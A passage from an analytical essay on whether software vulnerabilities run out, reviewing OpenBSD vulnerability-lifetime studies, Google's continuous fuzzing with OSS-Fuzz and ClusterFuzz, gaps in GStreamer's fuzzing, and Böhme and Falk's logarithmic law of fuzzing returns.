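Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* supplied better data for one system, OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long made security a priority. If OpenBSD wasn't running out of flaws, systems that received less attention presumably weren't either.

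OpenBSD split from NetBSD, another free system, and its first release, version 2.0, came out in late 1996. Before version 2.2, its developers audited the code extensively and fixed numerous flaws without reporting them. The study begins with version 2.3, from May 1998, so it excludes the flaws fixed in that first audit.

Rescorla's paper lists 68 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD, 70 for NetBSD and 152 for FreeBSD, a related system. These raw counts are the nearest thing to a comparison with unaudited code. OpenBSD came from NetBSD, and the small difference between their counts is weak evidence against the audit's effectiveness. The two systems share code, so one discovery can count against both, and OpenBSD's developers were actively looking for flaws to report.

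Ozment and Schechter combined OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases and collected 140 vulnerabilities reported by November 2005. They then searched old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in version 3.7, fourteen releases later, were also unchanged since 2.3. The true share is probably higher, because renaming a file made all its lines count as new.

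Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. A standard test for trends also showed a decline, but the result became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year.

This delay helps to explain why Rescorla found no decline. He had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat. OpenBSD's developers fixed 22 old flaws in the first 18 months or so and 29 in the next 18, so a three-year study would have missed the decline there too. His results for Windows NT and Solaris are harder to explain this way, because he had about seven years of data for both. Ozment and Schechter blame his database, which often failed to record that older versions shared a flaw. But Rescorla pointed out that this error makes flaws look younger and depletion look faster, so it should have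 made a decline easier to find.

The decline in OpenBSD was also slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. This figure is a minimum because some flaws were still undiscovered in 2005, and because the time is counted from May 1998 even for flaws that were older.

The code that each version added or changed had between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the average was about 0.007. Version 2.4 had the highest density, and it added encryption software that probably attracted extra scrutiny. Several of the zeros were for the newest versions, which people had had little time to search. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of code in a release and the number of flaws in it.

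### Whether people had stopped looking

Fewer reports could mean that searchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on effort. However, their table of when each flaw appeared and when developers fixed it allows a comparison of old and new code in the same product over the same months, which holds overall effort roughly constant. Leaving out the middle of the fifteen release periods gives two spans of about three and a half years each.

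| Where the flaw first appeared | First seven periods | Last seven periods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from before May 1998 | 55 | 29 | −47% |
| Newer code | 18 | 31 | +72% |
| All code | 73 | 60 | −18% |

People found more flaws in the newer code in the later period, so they had not stopped looking for flaws in OpenBSD. They may have shifted their attention to the newer code, which also grew from almost nothing to nearly two-fifths of the system. Still, the contrast with the older code makes it more likely that the older code really did have fewer flaws left.

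The bottom row is closer to what users and developers experienced. Old flaws turned up about half as often, but total reports fell by only 18% because flaws in newer code offset most of the decline.

The same effect complicates a test of diminishing returns in *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012). Economic models of security usually assume that the same investment improves security less over time. If so, Neuhaus and Plattner reasoned, developers should fix vulnerabilities less and less often as the remaining ones become rarer and harder. They traced published vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them in Mozilla's programs (292 security advisories), the Apache web server (66 vulnerabilities) and Tomcat, which runs Java web applications (21). They found no convincing decline in the rate of fixes and concluded that easily fixed vulnerabilities were not running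 out yet.

The result for each project has its own problem:

- Mozilla's rate fell by 93% from its peak in 2007, but probably because its developers were moving to a new code repository that the study didn't cover.
- Tomcat's rate rose. But none of its vulnerability reports up to 2007 identified the change that fixed the flaw, so the rise partly reflects better records.
- Apache's rate was roughly constant from 2007. This is the most usable of the three, though Neuhaus and Plattner had to match flaws to fixes by hand and could not place 34 of 100.

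Neuhaus and Plattner also counted code changes, and fixing the 29 bugs in one Mozilla advisory took 85 changes. Most importantly, they included flaws in new code. The rate of fixing would stay steady if developers added new flaws about as fast as the old ones ran out. Their study therefore doesn't contradict the OpenBSD result, but it suggests that depleting old flaws may not reduce a software maker's workload.

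### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added data on the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities for OpenBSD and 1,630 for Firefox. They dated each flaw by finding which release had introduced the lines of code that the fix changed.

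Of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 149 were found before Ozment and Schechter's study ended and 114 afterwards. The rate fell from about 20 a year to about eight. Vulnerability density also fell with almost every release of OpenBSD, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that both became more secure over time.

Part of the fall in density comes from the method. Shi and colleagues counted the flaws found in each release by 2020, which gave people 22 years to find flaws in the 1998 version but only months for the newest. They acknowledge that the latest releases may contain more flaws than they counted. By their figures, a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 7.3 years, so the counts for releases after about 2013 are probably incomplete.

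The finding about new code is more robust. The density of flaws in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend, so today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code". There had been less time to find flaws in recent releases, which should have made recent code look better than it is, yet it still showed no steady improvement. OpenBSD's gains therefore seem to come mainly from removing old flaws, which is relevant to Google's later decision to write new Android code in safer languages.

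The median lifetimes in this study, 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox, look shorter than the earlier ones, but the studies dated flaws differently. When a fix touched lines of different ages, Shi and colleagues dated the flaw from the newest line, while Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date whenever they were in doubt. The shorter lifetimes therefore don't show that people were finding flaws faster.

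On average, Firefox's code contained 46 flaws per million lines that people found only later, compared with four for OpenBSD. Shi and colleagues partly credit OpenBSD's code audit and built-in defences for the difference. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because Firefox has many more users, pays outsiders for bugs and attracts more people looking for flaws. The study also counted each Firefox bug separately, but counted several OpenBSD flaws as one if a single patch fixed them all.

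### Can the supply run out?

Old flaws can become rarer without ever running out, and the curve that fits OpenBSD best has this property. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering on the old flaws. Exponential models, which assume a fixed stock that shrinks towards zero, did not fit. Only Musa's logarithmic model did, in which

reports per day = λ₀ / (1 + t/T)

Here t is the time since May 1998, λ₀ is the initial rate, and T determines how quickly the rate falls. They estimated 0.051 reports a day at the start and 0.024 at the end, which implies a T of about 6.7 years.

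The total number of reports under this curve is λ₀ × T × ln(1 + t/T), which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit. Ozment and Schechter report that, according to the model, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by 2005, which would leave about 42. But the same curve gives about 50 more reports over the next 7.5 years at the same level of effort, and more after that, so 67.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share found out of a fixed total.

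This is the same curve as K × ln(1 + e/T), derived earlier from Anderson's work, where T is the testing done before release. By this estimate, the code in version 2.3 behaved as if people had already searched it for 6.7 years at the later pace. Doubling that earlier scrutiny would have cut reports over the 7.5 years by about 41%. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that effort was steady. It also can't separate out the audit's effect, because much of the code was older than OpenBSD and had already been in use for years.

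Jonathan Spring goes further in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, arguing that vulnerabilities are "dense" in the loose sense that there is always another one to find. He reasons that a procedure that could sort every state of any program into secure and insecure would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Spring writes that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states. Because computer memory is finite, checking them all is possible in principle. But even if a proof tool could summarise each kilobyte in one statement, the number of combinations would still have about a million digits.

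These arguments show that nobody can certify large programs in general as free of flaws. They don't show that any particular program has flaws left, since a space too big to search may contain nothing harmful. They also don't show how hard any remaining flaws are to find. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost an attacker more than it is worth, which is the question that matters most for a budget. Much like Rescorla, he advises keeping up good engineering but putting more emphasis on fast patching and on systems that can withstand a break-in.

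### The flaw from the 1990s

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic said it had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. According to Anthropic, the oldest found by then was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which has since been patched.

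The flaw is in OpenBSD's code for selective acknowledgement, a feature of the TCP protocol that lets a receiving computer report which pieces of data have arrived, so that the sender resends only the missing ones. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes the flaw as a chain of two bugs. An attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

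Anthropic's staff asked the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, SecureWorld reports. The model then read the source code, formed hypotheses and tested them against a running copy of the software.

The discovery shows that decades of expert reading left at least one serious flaw in code that handles untrusted network traffic. It also shows that every count above omits flaws that had not yet been found. This one was in nearly all the OpenBSD releases that Shi and colleagues studied, but they could not include it in their density figures.

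But it doesn't show that the audit failed to reduce the number of flaws. Extended to 2026, Musa's curve still gives three or four reports a year of flaws from 1998, assuming steady effort and that all the old code is still in use, so one such find is compatible with the decline Ozment and Schechter measured. It is also an extreme case, since Anthropic singled it out as the oldest of thousands of finds across many systems. Estimating how many flaws the audit left would require knowing how many others the model found in OpenBSD and how much searching that took.

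A more informative test would give such a model the source code of version 2.3 and count how many of the 87 known old flaws it finds. If it found half of them, along with 20 that nobody had reported, a rough estimate would be that 40 flaws had gone unreported since 1998. But reports of the 87 are public, so the model may have learned about them in training. It would then find known flaws more easily than unknown ones, and the estimate of the unknown ones would be too low.

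## Continuous fuzzing at Google

In OpenBSD, old flaws became rarer, but developers kept adding new ones. One response is to search every new version soon after developers write it. Google has used fuzzing to do this for its Chrome browser since late 2011, and for open-source software maintained by others since 2016. The fuzzers find many new bugs within days, often before the faulty code reaches users. But they can only find bugs in code that someone has connected them to. One widely used media library still had at least 29 vulnerabilities after seven years in Google's programme.

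### From a code change to a verified fix

ClusterFuzz is the system Google built to fuzz Chrome, and OSS-Fuzz is a free service that runs ClusterFuzz on open-source projects. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the process, which has eight steps:

1. The project's developers write fuzz targets, small functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the code under test, such as the routine that opens an image file. They also supply instructions for building the software.
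2. OSS-Fuzz builds the current version, once a day by default, and uploads it to ClusterFuzz.
3. ClusterFuzz picks an input from a pool, changes it slightly (by flipping a bit, for example) and runs the program on it. If the changed input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, ClusterFuzz adds it to the pool. The pool therefore exercises more and more of the program.
4. Sanitizers, which are checks built into the test version of the program, watch for errors. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside the memory the program is allowed to use, and other sanitizers catch the use of uninitialised data or arithmetic with undefined results. Without them, the program would often carry on after such an error and nobody would notice.
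5. When a check fails, ClusterFuzz compares the failure with those it already knows and drops duplicates. It also cuts the input down to the part that triggers the failure.
6. ClusterFuzz then looks for the change that introduced the bug. *Raise or Check?* (2026) explains that it rebuilds the version halfway between one that fails and one that doesn't, tests it, and keeps halving the interval. Ten rounds are enough to search about 1,000 changes.
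7. It files a private report for the developers. The report becomes public 90 days later, or 30 days after a fix if that is sooner.
8. It reruns the failing input on later builds and marks the bug as fixed once the failure has gone.

Ding and Le Goues describe an integer overflow that developers introduced into binutils, a collection of programming tools, between 17 and 19 December 2019. ClusterFuzz reported it on 10 January and confirmed the fix 27 hours later. People wrote the fuzz target and the fix, and the other steps were automated.

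By April 2012 ClusterFuzz was running about 6,000 copies of Chrome at once and trying about 50 million test cases a day, according to the Chromium Blog's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012). Five years later, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that OSS-Fuzz was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an OSS-Fuzz target usually runs one small part of a program, while ClusterFuzz was running an entire browser.

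### Chrome's 44 out of 95

ClusterFuzz detected 95 distinct vulnerabilities in Chrome between the end of 2011, when Google brought it fully online, and late April 2012. Google fixed 44 of them (46%) before the faulty code reached a stable release, the version meant for ordinary users. This figure is unusually clear because it counts only vulnerabilities, not harmless crashes, and uses the stable release as the dividing line.

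But the 95 include only what ClusterFuzz found, not the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported in stable versions over the same months or any that were found later. If there were 60 of these, ClusterFuzz would have caught 44 out of 155 before release, or 28%. The 95 also leave out whatever Google's reviewers and other testers caught before release, so the figure doesn't measure Google's pre-release work as a whole.

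The timing biases the figure in the other direction. When a company starts fuzzing a product that is already on the market, some of the first bugs it finds shipped long ago, so it can no longer catch them before release. Some of the other 51 vulnerabilities were probably bugs like these. In code written after ClusterFuzz was running, Google probably fixed more than 46% of the vulnerabilities ClusterFuzz found before they shipped. The Chromium Blog predicted that new vulnerabilities in stable releases would become "increasingly less common" as the system grew.

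Finding a flaw early doesn't always prevent a report after release, since outsiders might never have found it. Chang and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz found 264 potential vulnerabilities in 47 projects in its first five months, and that Google knew of at least one that an independent researcher had also found. The real overlap could be much larger, because "at least one" is a minimum and attackers don't announce what they find. If the overlap was small, though, most of these finds did little to reduce the number of reports in the short run. They still reduced the number of flaws left in the software, which would matter more once outsiders searched harder.

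### When the bugs appear

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bug reports from 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. Where ClusterFuzz could identify the change that introduced a bug, the median time from that change to the report was five days. The median time from the report to a verified fix was 5.3 days. At the time of data collection, developers had not fixed 22% of the bugs, often because the failure was hard to reproduce.

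Most of these bugs were not serious vulnerabilities. About 52% mainly allowed an attacker to crash or stall the program, 14% were memory errors that could leak data, and only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker run code. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) found in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* that OSS-Fuzz classed 21% of the bugs in their later sample as security-related.

Very few of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds appear in the public CVE catalogue. Ding and Le Goues found CVE entries citing an OSS-Fuzz report for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs. If 21% of their bugs were security-related too, about 2% of those had such an entry. The count is conservative, since some entries may not cite the report, but a history based on CVEs would still miss almost everything OSS-Fuzz found.

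Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied when bugs turn up after a project joins. They reconstructed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects with at least a year of coverage measurements. Nearly all projects had one session a day. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which the fuzzer found a bug that developers later fixed.

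| Session | Projects in which the fuzzer found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The high rates at the start come from a backlog of bugs that were in the code before the project joined. Even well-tested projects had such a backlog. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes two image-processing libraries that others had already widely fuzzed and audited. One researcher had remarked that ImageMagick no longer contained any bugs that were trivial to find by fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz nevertheless found new bugs within hours of each library joining. Anderson similarly observed that a second tester quickly finds bugs in software that the first considered reliable.

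At one session a day, the later rate of 2.19% means that in about eight sessions a year the fuzzer finds something in a typical project. Shirai and colleagues followed projects for up to 2,263 sessions, more than six years of daily fuzzing, and the rate fell only slightly after the first month.

The code kept changing, so this doesn't mean that the original backlog was endless. Shirai and colleagues compared coverage (the share of the code that the fuzzer executes) before and after each session. Coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug and in 39% of those that didn't. It had fallen in 28% of the sessions that found a bug, which they attribute to developers adding large amounts of code that the existing inputs didn't reach. New code seems to bring new bugs, though the comparison can't show whether the fuzzer found them because its coverage changed or because there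 were more bugs to find.

In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) reached a similar conclusion from about 23,000 reports. They classed 77% of the bugs as regressions, meaning they could identify the change that introduced each one. They found that only 20% of the first bugs reported in a project are regressions, but the share rises to 92% after a few hundred reports, because by then the fuzzer has worked through the backlog and finds mainly recent mistakes.

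The abstract of their paper also gives a constant rate of three to four reports a week after the initial burst. This can't be the average for all projects, because Ding and Le Goues's sample had only about 76 bugs per project over more than four years, and three a week would come to more than 600. The rate more likely applies to large, busy projects that eventually get hundreds of reports.

Keller and colleagues tested directly whether projects improve. They fitted a trend line to the reports for each of 562 projects, and the rate of reports fell in 94.6%. They then removed the bugs they could trace to code older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. With those bugs removed, the rate fell in only 51.9% of projects, about what would be expected by chance. Most of the projects were growing, so some may have improved per line of code even where the count stayed flat. Even so, the result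 resembles the one for new code in OpenBSD.

### Five days or 324 days

Keller and colleagues also report that the median bug lived for 324 days, which seems to contradict the five days in Ding and Le Goues's study. The 324 days run until the bug was fixed, not until it was detected, but this makes little difference because the median time from report to fix was only two days.

| Study | What it timed | Median |
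|---|---|---|
| Ding and Le Goues | From the change that ClusterFuzz identified to the report | 5 days |
| Ding and Le Goues | From the report to a verified fix | 5.3 days |
| Keller and colleagues | From the change that last touched the faulty lines to the fix | 324 days |
| Keller and colleagues | From the report to the fix | 2 days |

The gap exists mainly because the studies timed different bugs. To date a bug, ClusterFuzz has to find an earlier version that it can build and that doesn't fail. Often no such version exists for a bug that was there before the project joined OSS-Fuzz, so the five-day median excludes it. Keller and colleagues instead searched the source-code history, which goes back further. Of the 8,114 bugs they traced, 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

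A mix like this can have a long median lifespan even if the fuzzer finds nearly all new bugs quickly. Suppose 53 of 100 bugs are new, 47 are old, and every old bug lived longer than every new one. The median then falls at about the 50th of the 53 new bugs, ranked from shortest-lived to longest-lived, so it exceeds the lifespan of roughly 94% of them. The real effect is smaller because some old bugs entered the code shortly before the project joined. Still, a median of 324 days over all bugs is a poor guide to how long a typical new bug survives.

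The two methods can also give the same bug different ages. Suppose a developer adds code that passes an oversized value to a ten-year-old function, and another developer fixes the problem by adding a check to that function. ClusterFuzz would date the bug to the new code, because the program didn't fail before it was added. Keller and colleagues started from the lines that the fix altered and would probably have arrived at the ten-year-old code. This may partly explain why Zhu and Böhme classed 77% of bugs as regressions, while only 53% of the bugs Keller and colleagues traced were newer than the project's first report. In addition, Keller and colleagues could trace fewer than a fifth of the 44,102 reports they collected, and those may not be typical.

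They compare their 324 days with a median of 438 days for security bugs in an earlier study by Li and Paxson, and suggest that OSS-Fuzz shortened bugs' lifespans. The comparison is weak because the earlier study covered different software and only security bugs. The five-day figure is better evidence of speed, but only for new bugs that the fuzzer can find.

Such bugs take about five days to detect and another five to fix. If a project releases a new version every 90 days and developers introduce bugs at random times, roughly 11% of these bugs will still be unfixed at the next release. With a release every 30 days, about a third will be. Continuous fuzzing should therefore let developers fix most of the new bugs it finds quickly before they reach released software. How much that reduces later discoveries depends on how many vulnerabilities fuzzing can't find.

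### Seven years of fuzzing GStreamer

OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024, several of them high-risk. GStreamer is the default multimedia framework of the GNOME desktop. On Ubuntu, it runs whenever a user plays a video in the standard player or the system makes thumbnails for a folder of media files.

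GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes this mainly to low coverage. GStreamer had two active fuzz targets, which together executed about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL, a heavily studied encryption library, had 139 targets, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. A flaw in code the fuzzer never runs has a rate rᵢ of zero in the formula for expected finds, so seven more years of the same fuzzing would not expose it.

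The starting inputs were also a problem. Fuzzing usually starts from a large collection of sample files, but GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains that this works less well for multimedia formats. The researcher therefore built a program to generate MP4 files as inputs. Better-directed fuzzing could evidently still find bugs in GStreamer, so the seven years of fuzzing did not show the most that fuzzing can do.

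A project with a high coverage figure can still contain untested code. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* that OSS-Fuzz measures coverage against the lines reachable from the fuzz targets. If part of a project has no target, the figure may leave that part out.

A project's OSS-Fuzz build can also leave out software that the project depends on. Poppler, Ubuntu's default library for displaying PDF files, had 16 fuzz targets and about 60% coverage, which GitHub considers above average. But Ubuntu's document viewer also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, and the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include it. The GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and a colleague used it to take over a computer when the victim opened a malicious file.

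GitHub's third example is Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, such as where a photograph was taken. Researchers reported new vulnerabilities in it after more than three years of continuous fuzzing. GitHub says people who test media software concentrate on the code that reads files, because it is the obvious target for an attacker, and neglect the code that writes them.

Someone checking the coverage reports and writing more fuzz targets could have closed all three gaps. GitHub says many developers instead treat enrolment as an item to tick off, feel "protected by Google" and stop paying attention. Some projects' software fails to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing it at all. Shirai and colleagues cite a finding that 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail. In 2024 a security review of the download tool cURL found that its developers had accidentally reduced their fuzzing coverage drastically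 without noticing.

Görz and colleagues, however, followed 342 C and C++ projects and found that coverage and the rate of finding bugs held up well on average, even when nobody updated the fuzz targets. About 5% of targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. For most projects, code that the fuzzer has never reached is therefore probably a bigger concern than lost coverage.

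More coverage would still miss some flaws. A fuzzer can run a line of code without trying the value that makes it fail. GitHub gives the example of a function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure, although it divides by zero when one field in the input equals 4,312. Another flaw, in the library libxml2, needs an input of more than two gigabytes, far above the limit that common fuzzers set. A third, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers normally run each input for a fraction of a second.

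Fuzzers also find only bugs that cause a failure they can recognise, such as a crash, and a program that lets the wrong person log in doesn't crash. Keller and colleagues compared the kinds of error that OSS-Fuzz detects with the kinds in the projects' CVE entries. Whole categories of CVE, such as faulty authentication, missing permission checks and weak encryption, had no match among the fuzzer's bugs. Only 9.2% of the fuzzer's bugs were of a kind that also appeared among the same project's CVEs. That figure is a share of the fuzzer's bugs, so it doesn't measure what share of vulnerabilities fuzzing would catch, and it depends on how people label errors. But it suggests that outsiders and fuzzers find largely different kinds of bug, which limits how much more fuzzing can reduce outsiders' reports.

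GitHub chose its three cases because fuzzing had missed vulnerabilities in them. The cases show how vulnerabilities get past OSS-Fuzz, but not how often they do.

### Who writes the fuzz targets

Görz and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. *Raise or Check?* reports that it was fuzzing 1,320 projects by August 2025. The bug totals include both bugs caught within days and bugs that had been in released software for years, so they can't be used to calculate the share caught before release.

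A project like GStreamer needs people who know the code well enough to write fuzz targets for the other four-fifths. Computing power is no longer the obvious constraint. Google has tried to pay for this work. In 2017 it offered $1,000 to projects that joined OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 to those that integrated it fully. Google reserved part of the money for efficient targets that covered more than 80% of the code. Görz and colleagues describe later terms that reward coverage above 50% or an increase of at least 10%.

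OSS-Fuzz has also begun to use large language models to write fuzz targets. Görz and colleagues say developers still write and maintain most targets by hand, despite many attempts at automation. GitHub hopes that AI agents will soon take over finding and filling gaps in coverage, and has published its own fuzzing workflow built on such agents. Making fuzz targets easier to write would help most where nobody has written any, as in much of GStreamer or in DjVuLibre. It would help less with flaws that appear only with one exact value, a huge input or hours of running time, and on its own it wouldn't help with errors that a sanitizer can't recognise.

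## What each additional vulnerability costs a fuzzer

GStreamer's fuzzing missed so much mainly because nobody had connected most of the code to a fuzzer. A maker that already has good fuzz targets can run them on more machines. This is an efficient way to find the same bugs sooner but not to find more bugs, since each additional bug may take about twice as many machines as the one before. Outsiders who run the same fuzzer on the released product face the same increase.

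### Four CPU-years of fuzzing

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what a fuzzer gains from more computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, Google's LibFuzzer and AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

- LibFuzzer ran on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz for six hours each, four times over.
- It also ran for six hours, 20 times over, on 25 benchmark programs that each contain at least one known vulnerability.
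- AFL ran ten times on six other programs, for 96 hours on five of them and for 90 days on libxml2.

They measured vulnerability discovery by counting the known vulnerabilities found in the benchmark and the LibFuzzer runs that ended in a crash. They also used four measures of coverage, two for each fuzzer.

The time needed to find a given set of bugs fell in proportion to the number of machines. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the benchmark, and 512 machines would take less than a minute. The number of bugs found in a fixed time rose much more slowly, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of machines doubled. In eight-minute runs on the benchmark, 32 machines found only about four more vulnerabilities than one machine.

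Böhme and Falk estimated the times for 512 machines by dividing the times recorded on one machine by 512, which assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. The first result therefore follows from the assumption. The second does come from measurement, but it shows only that a fuzzer finds roughly the same number of additional bugs each time its running time doubles. Real clusters do worse than the assumption implies. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their inputs scaled little better than 32 fuzzers with no coverage feedback.

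A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 97% of the variation in the vulnerability counts. Cumulative counts always rise fairly smoothly, so this fit is less impressive than it sounds. The vulnerability data also came from runs of six hours or less. AFL's results were more mixed. For three of its six programs, the number of inputs it saved for reaching new code grew by a constant amount per doubling, and for the other three it grew even more slowly. On Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more than eight did. On libxml2, growth suddenly sped up again during the longer run. Böhme and Falk therefore word their law cautiously, saying that exponentially more machines find "only linearly more" bugs, or fewer.

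### Why finds grow with the logarithm of effort

Suppose each input has a probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i, whatever the fuzzer tried before. The chance that n inputs all miss the flaw is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so

expected finds after n inputs = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ], summed over every flaw i

For small pᵢ, this is the earlier formula for expected finds, with inputs as the unit of effort.

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, the chance that the fuzzer has found it is about 10% after 100,000 inputs, 63% after a million and 90% after 2.3 million. Raising the chance from 10% to 90% therefore takes 23 times as many inputs, which is a small difference if some flaws are billions of times harder to trigger than others.

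Now suppose the probabilities spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. There are then as many flaws between one in a million and one in two million as between one in two million and one in four million. Each doubling of n brings another such group within reach. If every group contains d flaws,

expected finds after 2n inputs − expected finds after n inputs = d

The number of flaws found therefore grows with the logarithm of n. In a talk published by Never Work in Theory, Böhme said that at any given effort the fuzzer has almost certainly found some flaws and almost certainly missed others, and the chance of having been found is changing only for the few in between. Plotted against the logarithm of n, that chance follows an S-shaped curve for each flaw, and many such curves add up to something close to a straight line. Böhme and Falk simulated this with discovery probabilities spread over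 32 doublings. The line was bumpy for ten flaws and nearly straight for 1,000.

The law fails if all flaws are equally easy to find. If each input had a one-in-a-million chance of finding each of 1,000 flaws, the fuzzer would find about 630 after a million inputs, 860 after two million and 980 after four million, and would soon have found them all. Böhme and Falk infer from the straight lines in their data that real flaws' chances of being found are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, but they have no independent evidence for this. But the logarithmic model that fitted OpenBSD's old flaws has the same shape as the law, and the exponential models, which describe equally easy flaws, didn't fit them.

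### What the next bug costs

Suppose one machine finds 10 bugs in a day, and each further bug requires twice as many machines.

| Bugs found in a day | Machines needed | Machines added for the last bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | – |
| 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | 32 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 25 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| 30 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

More machines soon stop being worth buying for the maker. The first 31 extra machines find five more bugs, and the next 32 find one. If the maker has 32 similar programs, running one machine on each would find 320 bugs in a day, compared with 15 if all 32 machines ran on one program. One practitioner suggested, based on Böhme and Falk's results, that "fuzzing everything a little" is well worth doing.

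Outsiders with the same fuzzer face the same curve, but the maker has already been along part of it. Suppose the maker runs n inputs and fixes every bug it finds, and outsiders then run m inputs of their own. They find a new bug only if all n of the maker's inputs missed it and at least one of theirs hits it. Their expected number of new bugs is therefore the number that n + m inputs would find, minus the number that n inputs would find. In this example,

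outsiders' expected new finds = log₂(1 + m/n)

This has the same form as K × ln(1 + e/T), derived earlier from Anderson's work. If outsiders spend 1,000 machine-days, the results are:

| Maker's machine-days before release | Outsiders' expected new finds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 32 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 |

Outsiders with a thousand times the maker's computing power find only about ten more bugs than the maker does. But if the maker doubles its own fuzzing from one machine-day to two, it removes only one of those ten. To remove nearly all of them, it has to fuzz more than all the outsiders combined.

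Fuzzing before release has a larger effect on how much work an attack takes. An attacker may need only one bug, and by the formula, outsiders have to run as many inputs as the maker did to find one new bug on average. Each time the maker doubles its fuzzing, it doubles the number of inputs that anyone using the same method needs to find that bug.

In a larger example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so it fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. By their law, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more. They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds any at about 15% or less, which looks too low. Going from 2.5 million machines to 5 million is a doubling, which on a logarithmic scale is 15% of a hundredfold increase. It should therefore yield 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average,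 which gives roughly a 50% chance of finding at least one.

### Estimating what is left

A fuzzing run that finds no vulnerabilities still provides evidence about how much is left to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of animals. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and each program behaviour, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species.

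The simplest of these methods is the Good–Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I.J. Good invented it, and their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher is its best-known setting. It is

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs run. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 60 different behaviours, five of them only once. The estimate is 5 in 10,000, so the next new behaviour should take about 2,000 more inputs. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 10,000 inputs at random and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been if its behaviour occurred exactly once, which is true of five inputs in 10,000.

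Böhme used AFL to fuzz libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about one in 142,000 per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the chance was one in 1.3 million. At AFL's speed, the expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

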